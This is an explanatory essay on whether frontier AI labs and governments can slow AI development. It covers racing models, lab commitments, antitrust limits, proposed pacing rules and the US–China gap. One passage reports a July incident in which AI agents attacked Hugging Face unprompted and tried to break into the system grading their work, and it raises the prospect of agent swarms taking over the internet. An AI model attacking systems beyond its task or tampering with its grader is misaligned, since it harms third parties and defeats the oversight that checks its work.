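At even odds, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. These thresholds are low because the hazard in the example is so high that a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race. If the hazard were 40 percent lower, firms would be certain to race unless they thought the chance that their rival was rational was above about 38 percent.

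A small improvement in monitoring can also make firms less likely to stop, although a large one would help. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it knows, and if both firms do this, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8 percent, rational firms might stop together if news of a rival's choice takes three times as long to arrive as the catastrophe. They always race if the two take equally long, and stopping together becomes possible again if the news takes half as long.

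A rival executive who sincerely thinks the danger is small will keep going, just as a crazy one would. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk gave one another a little reason for trust when they backed Amodei's September call for pacing.

### If the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion by simple algebra. Let π be the chance that an AI system is safe, *V* its value to the winner, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the harm that a catastrophe does to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

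- going first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- going second: −(1 − π)*D*

The loss from a catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out, and a player prefers to go first whenever *V* is above *I*/π. With a cost of 1, an even chance of safety and a catastrophe loss of 10, players deploy once the prize exceeds 2, even though they expect to lose by deploying unless the prize exceeds 12. Tan, the economist who built the model, calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe loss is 20, the top of the range rises to 22, but players still deploy once the prize exceeds 2.

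Tan's result depends on the assumption that a player who waits goes second, while the rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the moment the player would have. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a rival may respond to a stop by stopping too, so waiting can reduce the danger. The labs' executives say they want an option that Tan doesn't consider, in which nobody deploys yet. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out when Tan compares going first with going second, but it would not cancel out in a comparison with nobody deploying. Tan's model therefore shows why nobody wants to be second, but it doesn't rule out rivals waiting together.

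Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He attributes the difference to timing, since their players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it and take the rival's acceleration for granted.

Whether companies can slow down voluntarily also depends on how much second place is worth. Tan assumes it is worth almost nothing, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms keep earning. Their assumption fits the market of 2026 better, since several labs sell competing models and none has locked the others out. Tan's may fit better later, if one lab's AI starts improving itself faster than anyone else can match. Labs that hope to slow down voluntarily therefore have reason to start before then, while second place is still worth having.

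### What the labs have done

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead. The same reasoning applies in the middle range of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where slowing down benefits a developer only if its rival slows down too. The episode also shows that rivals have little reason to rely on such a promise, since Anthropic could withdraw it by publishing a new version of its own policy.

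In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). This is good evidence that a lab will give up some sales for safety, but weak evidence that it will slow down, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Skipping one release while training the next changes what customers get, but not necessarily how fast the most advanced models improve. OpenAI's partial pause in training in August 2026 came closer to slowing development.

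The labs have made the most progress in giving outsiders access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR as an example of how to shorten the time between a lab building a model and its rivals finding out about it.

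For that to work, though, rivals have to know how fast a lab is moving, and Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep useful information from them. A lab can in principle reveal its speed without revealing its methods, and METR's public estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is roughly the right kind of signal. But the estimate showed that Anthropic was speeding up, and under the strategy that sustains pacing in the model, rivals would respond by racing.

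In November Anthropic also adopted a voluntary limit on AI improving itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps toward the legislation Amodei wants, and he hopes to formalize them over time. Until then Anthropic can undo them, as it undid its pause commitment. This limit could also hurt the company more than evaluators do, if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the building of AI. That would make the limit a better test of Anthropic's intentions, provided outsiders can check whether the company keeps to it when doing so hurts its business.

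The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers the most companies but contains the weakest commitments on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the signatories agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, while the White House considered making the framework binding.

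The accord sets no speed limit, so a lab could pass every audit while doubling its pace. The accord might still help indirectly, though not quickly. If it speeds up safety work, labs would give up less by slowing down, and if it gets them used to outside inspection, a speed limit would be easier to verify later.

In 2026, labs accepted inspection and delayed particular products, but the record does not yet show any lab slowing down for long because a rival did. This is roughly what one would expect if the labs are in the range where both racing and pacing are possible and are still racing, or if they privately think the danger is too low to justify pacing.

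### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a careful company can make its competitors more careful. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a lab adopts a responsible practice and attracts researchers and customers with it, which pushes competitors to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

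The labs' later actions give this some support. Anthropic published its first policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI's embedded evaluators came a month after Anthropic's. But the British government had also been asking labs for safety policies in 2023, so recruitment can't fully explain the pattern. The practices that spread were also ones that slow a lab down only a little. Persuading a rival to promise a pause is much harder, and Anthropic itself abandoned its own promise to do so.

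Amodei admits there is a "real tension" in the strategy. A lab has more influence on the others when it leads, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He insists that the race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Critics say safety-minded labs make the AI race more dangerous by joining it. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with AI. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each new lab added a competitor, and in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors mean more danger.

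*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains how good intentions could make this worse. A lab that thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to the difference between the two chances of safety times the harm from a catastrophe. In the example with a harm of 10, if the lab puts its own chance of safety at 60 percent and its rival's at 50, the extra reason is worth 1. That equals the cost of deploying, so the lab would go first for any prize, however small. The worse the lab expects a catastrophe to be, the stronger this reason becomes. If each lab thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe, both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

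The strongest reply is that if Anthropic had never existed, most of its researchers would presumably have built AI at OpenAI or Google, with fewer colleagues who shared their worries. That makes Anthropic's net effect on the speed of AI development smaller than its size suggests, but not zero, since a third serious competitor gives the other two a reason to hurry.

Nobody has measured whether the better safety practices outweigh the added speed. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he is judging his own company. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests a more demanding test, which is whether a careful lab that gets ahead eventually uses its lead to wait. The pacing strategy depends on the leader, because only the leader can hold the frontier still by stopping, so the lead is valuable mostly if the lab uses it that way.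 If Anthropic gets ahead and stays ahead at full speed, the field will have sped up for little benefit.

### Why the labs can't just agree

The obvious way for the labs to build trust would be to agree on a limit, but that could be illegal in the United States.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as deals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering whether they had benefits. They judge others by their effect on competition. Companies that lose in court may owe customers three times the harm they caused.

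Companies have faced antitrust action for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI labs would say that an agreement to slow down protected the public, whereas those agreements harmed it. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' society, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a group of competitors can't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

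No court appears to have ruled on an agreement to slow AI. A narrow agreement, such as a shared safety test before release, would have a much better chance of being upheld than a cap on research. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, falls between the two. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses the relevant work, and the others hear about it and pause related work too. They resume only when adequate precautions are in place. If the labs promised one another to do this, each pause would be a joint decision by competitors to withhold something from the market.

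In Tan's model, nobody has a reason to go first if the winner and loser split the proceeds equally. Antitrust law also blocks this arrangement, because American courts have treated the pooling of profits by competitors as illegal.

Labs still have several legal options. Any lab can slow down on its own, even if it bases that decision on what it expects its rivals to do. Fudenberg and Koh's result therefore matters in practice, because the firms in their model pace themselves without a contract. Labs can also lobby together for a law that limits all of them, or ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a particular plan. They can't safely exchange private assurances that would make each confident the others will slow down too. Even an evaluator that works inside several labs should probably publish what it learns about their speed instead of passing it from one lab to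 another.

Antitrust law therefore makes it harder for labs to promise jointly to slow down, but it is a weak reason for any one lab not to have slowed down on its own.

### Stopping alone

Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks lab executives dismiss the idea of stopping alone too quickly. He argues that doing so can be rational when the danger is high enough, and complains that the executives are interested only in acting together. He thinks fewer than ten people, including the heads of the labs and a few political leaders, could slow AI down if they agreed to.

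High danger changes the answer because a lab collects its winnings only if it survives. Suppose that by stopping, a lab lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 60 percent. Its chance of survival doubles, so it comes out ahead if it keeps more than half of what it would otherwise have owned. If stopping lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, its chance of survival hardly changes, and it would have to keep about 98 percent. In Gan's example, the restrained lab loses by holding back because it keeps slightly too little.

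The person who runs an AI company has more at stake than its expected profit. An executive whose lab falls to third place is still rich and has a family and a future. By stopping, that person may give up only a small part of what a catastrophe would take away, so an executive could sensibly stop at a much lower level of danger than a profit-maximizing firm would.

Amodei seems to accept the principle. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he believes it can be done and that the danger depends on who does it and how. Irving is less confident that the labs' methods will work on systems smarter than people. They also have reason to disagree about how much one lab would achieve by stopping. If its researchers and chips moved to a competitor, its sacrifice would barely reduce the danger. The case for stopping alone is strongest for a lab with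 a clear lead, because its pause would hold the frontier back until someone caught up.

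## What could governments do to the pace, and should they be trusted with it?

If every lab waits for the others to slow down first, and antitrust law stops them from agreeing to do it together, a government could end the deadlock by limiting all of them at once. In 2026 some people inside the labs began asking for that.

In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. At the end of July, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI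 development". The letter didn't ask for a particular limit, so people could sign it without agreeing on how fast AI should go.

Amodei's September essay called for the slowdown itself. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most AI chips, disagreed, and Trump called the fears behind the essay a hoax. But the same month, his administration set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and got six companies to sign the White House accord.

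On November 30 Amodei published a second essay with what he calls an early outline of a federal law. Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Congress has little to vote on so far. The three existing bills that Amodei endorses are meant to restrain China, and none would slow an American lab.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco that somebody should perhaps pace AI development, and complains that no one knows what this means in practice. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

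### What would the extra time be for?

Amodei thinks this question had no good answer in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes labs could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two before models become critically powerful and spent it on alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants to use AI.

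The speedup in AI research since the summer and an incident in July convinced Amodei that the time had come. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unprompted. They also tried to break into the system that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The incident also supports his point about learning, since nobody could have studied such a swarm in 2023.

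Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a year or two of slower development would be enough for that, and thinks it would take many years. They disagree about how quickly safety research reduces the risks, which nobody has measured.

### Four possible rules

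A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four rules the American government could impose.

The simplest measure is a temporary pause, during which labs would have to spend all of their compute on serving customers, leaving none for training or experiments. The group considers this a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation. Labs could partly get around it by stockpiling training data, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

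Chips would also keep arriving during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reuses the 18-month takeoff from the model of racing labs, in which compute keeps doubling. A lab that pauses for the first 12 months has four times as many chips when it resumes. By Gan's formulas, it finishes only about five months late if it returns to its old division of compute. If catching up that fast is itself dangerous, the pause could backfire.

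A government could limit capability research without stopping it by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. The AI Futures Project suggests 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so labs would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of the code. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would then be paying for research that every rival could use. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise once the publication rules worked.

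A lab could evade the customer share by letting an outside company use its models to generate training data and then buying that data. The group therefore proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and that auditors work inside the labs to check that they comply.

Dean and Larsen have since worked out how such audits might work. A lab would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. The sorting is the weak point because, as they admit, they can't define capability research precisely. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on it, starting in January 2027, would delay the takeoff by a year. Gan's formulas give a delay of about ten months for the 70 and 25 percent shares, if the published safety work helps capabilities as much as another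 5 percent of compute would. These estimates aren't independent, because Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, which also published Dean and Larsen's proposal.

Another option is to forbid labs to use their newest models for AI research. In the AI Futures Project's version, a model could help with research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow labs a lot if AI turns out to be good at improving itself, but only a little if it doesn't, because old models would then be nearly as useful as new ones. The public would probably also get to use each model before it helped to build the next one. Compared with minimum shares, the rule would let labs go faster at first and slow them more as their models improved. To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. If the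 law made exceptions for testing and safety work, labs could disguise other research as either.

The most ambitious rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a lab causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would require the lab to keep that chance below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month. The 1 percent figure comes from the worked example that Gan borrowed for the racing model, in which a 40 percent risk remains under regulation. Spread over 18 months and three labs, that comes to about 1 percent a month for each lab. The group admits that this is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

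Under a ceiling, a lab gains from anything that makes its work safer, not only from slowing down. It might withdraw a misbehaving model, or choose algorithms that are ten times less efficient but easier to control. But nobody can prove that an assessor's estimate is biased. Labs could press assessors to lower it, and officials could press them to raise it for a company they disliked. The rule also sets no fixed delay, because the delay depends on how hard it is to make AI safe.

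In August the AI Futures Project called safety-case-based pacing its best guess at the ideal system once governments had time to prepare. By the end of November, the group's blog had published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which argues against relying on it yet because nobody knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors under pressure would probably approve such models anyway. Westover compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and intending to brake near the edge. Someone could also steal a lab's research and misuse it, even if every model the lab released were harmless. Westover would start immediately with cruder limits, such as a six-month wait before a new model can do AI research, and develop the science of risk assessment in the meantime.

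### Amodei's plan for Congress

Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, and it has five parts.

- Labs would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly an employee's access at every lab, as METR's staff already have at Anthropic.
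- Labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- Labs whose models reached certain levels of capability could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The assessments, tests and evaluators would mostly let the government see what labs are doing and stop a particular model. Only the waiting period and the capability thresholds would slow down a lab that did everything properly.

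Amodei calls the waiting period a speed limit. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any human intervention or understanding, and a wait gives people time to examine a model before it is used to develop its successor. He doesn't object to all use of AI in AI research, since labs have used models for years to write routine code and make chips run more efficiently.

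Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, if introduced in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer wait assume it applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

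Even under Lifland's assumptions, the speed limit would provide well under half of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The rest would have to come from longer waits or from the capability thresholds, which depend on the kind of safety judgment that Westover thinks nobody can yet make well.

### A limit on danger or a limit on delay

A government might want to promise that the danger from AI will stay below some level and that AI won't come so late that a rival gets ahead. Gan's paper is about when a government can keep both promises.

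Without any safety research, the last model of the takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the total is about 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the 18 it would need at full speed plus an allowed delay of 12. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep the danger under the ceiling without delaying the lab by more than 12 months.

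That is a bare minimum, because a lab that spends everything on safety never builds the last model. Gan also describes a workable plan, in which the lab does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then the lab's compute has quadrupled, so the old schedule uses an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, and at that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

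Customers, however, would get nothing for 30 months, and it is hard to see who would pay for the chips. If a government could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, it could choose a milder version, in which the lab spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then gives customers 39 percent of its compute. Better evidence about safety research would therefore greatly reduce the revenue lost under a strict limit, which is a good argument for funding the work to gather it now.

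Without that evidence, a government has to choose whether to leave the length of the delay or the level of danger uncertain. If it fixes the ceiling, the delay depends on how productive safety research is. A ceiling that delays AI by 12 months in Gan's scenario delays it by 25 months if the research is half as productive, and by 52 if it is a quarter as productive. If the government fixes shares of compute instead, labs reach each milestone on the same dates however productive the research is, but the danger varies. The economist Martin Weitzman analyzed a similar choice in 1974, between controlling prices and controlling quantities.

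Gan also compared the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, starting each time from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15 to 71 lower |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 21 to 68 lower |
| Ban on recent models in AI research | From 36 lower to 12 higher |
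| Ceiling on risk | From 74 lower to 24 higher |

The ceiling produced both the best result and the worst. It slows labs late in the takeoff, when they already have dangerous models, so if safety researchers learn little from the delay, everyone is exposed to those models for longer. Minimum shares slow labs from the beginning and helped in all ten cases. This supports Westover's preference for starting with crude limits, though for a different reason.

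The AI Futures Project makes a good argument for putting most of the delay late instead, because smarter models could help with safety research. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause works best right at the start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Starting in the tenth month is best only if half of what researchers learned early on also becomes useless for later models. Amodei's case for slowing down now also depends on whether lessons from today's models will carry over to much stronger ones, which is an open question.

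### Preparing now and restricting later

A government could also put off the decision while making sure it can act quickly. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call this "radical optionality". It means building information, expertise and authority now, and restricting development only if that proves necessary. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) similarly treats restraint as an ability that societies have to varying degrees, alongside their abilities to make AI safe and to measure the risk.

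The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes a conditional slowdown. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous, and at what level. If labs crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as building new AI applications. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute, lists measures meant to be worth taking even if a slowdown turns out to be unnecessary.

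The AI Futures Project proposes more specific preparations. Labs would try out a safety share of 5 to 20 percent, choose and vet auditors before anyone needs them, and pay for software and hardware that can confirm how a lab uses its chips.

Legal authority may be harder to prepare. The group believes the government could require pacing today, though it concedes that some of its proposals may need Congress. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that no existing law explicitly mentions shares of compute, frontier training runs or limits on capability. The president could try the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defense, but according to the commenter nobody has used it to pace a technology. The Supreme Court has also ruled that another emergency law doesn't let the president impose peacetime tariffs, so judges might well reject a similarly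 creative reading for AI. A blog comment is a weak source, but the concern is reasonable. If the government wants these options available, it probably needs Congress to authorize some of them.

Waiting can also use up the time that preparation was meant to save. The AI Futures Project warns that officials who plan to act once AI fully automates coding may change their minds, or may still be arguing about whether it has happened when AI passes a more dangerous milestone. Its members disagree about whether to impose strict limits today, but all want moderate limits now, partly for practice. Radical optionality works best if there is a clear warning and officials can respond within weeks. If AI research really is speeding up as METR's evidence suggests, the warning could come quite late.

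### Can officials know enough?

An old objection to planning is that planners lack the necessary knowledge. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among millions of people, and that prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. A hospital that would pay double for a better diagnostic model knows something about the value of speed that no official knows, as does an engineer who can see that a safety problem will be easier to solve with the next model. A rule that reserves 70 percent of compute for customers replaces thousands of such judgments with one number, and the people who suggested that number call their proposals tentative. A bad regulation can also survive for decades, whereas a company that divides its compute badly loses money and has to change.

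This is a strong argument against letting officials decide what AI is for. It is a weaker defense of the pace the market sets, because even when engineers and customers are well informed, prices leave out externalities such as the risk that labs impose on strangers. A few companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge and don't publish it, and a law could require them to disclose some of it.

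Officials could also cap the industry's total compute for capability research and leave its allocation to the market by letting labs trade allowances. The United States took a similar approach to sulfur dioxide from power plants in the 1990s. The government capped total emissions, and companies found the cheapest ways to cut them. With AI, however, the richest lab might buy most of the allowances and get far ahead of the others, which would be a serious danger of its own.

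Hayek's point counts most against a ceiling on assessed risk and least against a waiting period. A ceiling requires officials to act on estimates of something that has never happened, while a waiting period mainly requires them to know when a lab finished training a model.

### Whom would the rules protect?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture refers to companies shaping their industry's rules to keep rivals out. The writer Cory Doctorow, whose politics are far from Sacks's, has long argued that capture is easiest in an industry with a few giant companies, because they can agree on what to ask for. Frontier AI is such an industry. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has a large stake in AI startups, has warned that big companies use regulation to block small ones.

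Some of the proposed rules would do this. A new lab with plenty of chips but no customers couldn't use 70 percent of its compute on serving customers, so a required minimum share would keep it out of the market unless the law made an exception. Audits and risk assessments would also take up a larger part of a small lab's budget than of a large lab's.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is just as suspicious of the companies but reaches the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and he thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he doesn't think the industry should police itself or that Amodei should set the pace. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was, by Karpf's account, winning the race, and it was preparing to sell shares while describing a $30 trillion market. Even a sincere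 executive in that position has reason to favor rules his company can easily follow.

Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the charge of capture very well. A startup that builds products on other companies' models would be exempt, because the rules apply only at or near the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the federal law. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. The length of the waiting period is more suspicious. Amodei proposes two to three months, whereas the AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell AI models, suggested nine.

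Congress could answer much of Karpf's objection by hearing the labs' evidence but getting its numbers from someone else. Doing nothing would not reduce the labs' influence, because the same few companies would keep setting the pace without any rules.

### Could a government abuse the power?

A government with the power to stop dangerous training runs could also use it to punish a company whose chief executive has criticized the president. It could exempt its own military projects, or delay a model's public release while its intelligence agencies used the model. People who worry about powerful AI being misused have every reason to worry about governments misusing it, because governments already control police and armies.

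The risk of abuse depends very much on the rule. The AI Futures Project admits that its ceiling on risk would be especially vulnerable to abuse because it relies on an assessor's judgment. A rule based on shares of compute applies equally to every lab, so a government can't use it to single out an enemy. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a violation, but auditors could discover that more easily than a biased estimate of risk.

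Amodei's plan would give the government broad power to block models, though he wants a well-defined administrative process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he supports the power anyway because he sees the alternative as trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

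Competition between labs can concentrate power too. If one lab's AI improves itself too fast for any rival to keep up, the lab's executives could end up with more power than most governments, and no voters could remove them. The danger that officials will abuse their power is therefore a strong reason to prefer simple rules that leave them little discretion, but a much weaker reason to have no rules.

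### Would a temporary limit stay temporary?

Governments often keep restrictions long after the original reasons have faded. The American ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted more than fifty years. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives a financial reason why an AI slowdown could continue even if the government lifted a pause on time. Investors pay for AI's rapid progress because they expect it to continue. If a pause drove them away, the writer argues, an "AI winter" would probably follow, and progress would depend mostly on chips getting cheaper. Cheaper chips alone would take almost nine years to make a tenfold larger training run affordable, so a one-year pause could then delay progress by most of a decade.

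Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks there is little risk that people would take an extremely long time to restart AI development after a pause (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. History offers some support, since biologists who paused their work on recombinant DNA resumed most of it within about two years. But they didn't need hundreds of billions of dollars from investors to start again, as AI companies might. Grace also considers the harm from regulating too much tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

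Grace and wolajacy could both be right, because losing a decade is very different from stopping permanently. How much investors would panic depends on the rule. If labs had to use most of their chips to serve customers, they would keep earning money from existing models, and a waiting period of a few months would hardly affect sales. A full pause with no end date would frighten investors much more. Congress could write an expiration date into the law, so that the limit would end unless a majority voted to renew it. That would make a permanent pause less likely, though it wouldn't bring back investors who had already left.

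## Would slowing down in the United States hand the lead to China?

Congress can limit American labs but not Chinese ones. At Davos, Amodei gave this as his main reason for not slowing down, and it is probably the most common objection to an American law limiting the pace of AI development. The full argument has four premises.

1. Chinese labs are close behind American ones.
2. Chinese labs would keep going if American labs slowed down.
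3. They could catch up and take the lead without new American work to learn from.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that comes from going fast.

People who make the argument usually defend the first premise and take the rest for granted.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6 percent between the best American and Chinese models in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had been 9 percent in May and averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

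A gap in test scores doesn't measure how long it would take to close. If the best American model answers 90 questions out of 100 and the best Chinese model answers 87, American labs may have needed half a year to get from 87 to 90. Scores also bunch together near the top of a test, and public rankings leave out unreleased models.

The lead looks more substantial when measured in months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in August 2026 that it was about eight months, and the AI Futures Project estimated four to eight. IFP expected Chinese organizations to match the capabilities of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model from April, by the end of the year. The first premise is therefore true, but a lead of several months leaves room for some delay.

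### What export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. IFP estimates that the American side now produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but has only about ten times as much to use. The difference comes from American chips that Chinese companies still get. They buy some legally, including Nvidia's H200, and smuggle others. Chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung may also be filling orders from Chinese front companies. Chinese labs can also rent the most powerful chips abroad. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model as of August, on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand.

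In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Overseas data centers with Chinese customers must identify who uses their chips, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, too late to have influenced any current model.

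Legal chip sales to China seem to matter less than rentals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China has placed few orders for the H200 because it wants to build its own chips. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, though he was defending his government's policy.

The controls have affected China's chip supply more than its models. Training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year, so a country with a tenth of the compute should be roughly a year and a half behind, but China is about eight months behind. Chinese labs have closed part of the difference by using their chips more efficiently, which a shortage encourages, and part by learning from American models.

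### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a lab sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's developer may have spent heavily on trial and error to get those answers, and the lab that copies them avoids most of that cost. Distillation works less well when the model being trained is much smaller than the one it copies, so chip controls also limit how much Chinese labs can gain from it.

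On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Labs everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

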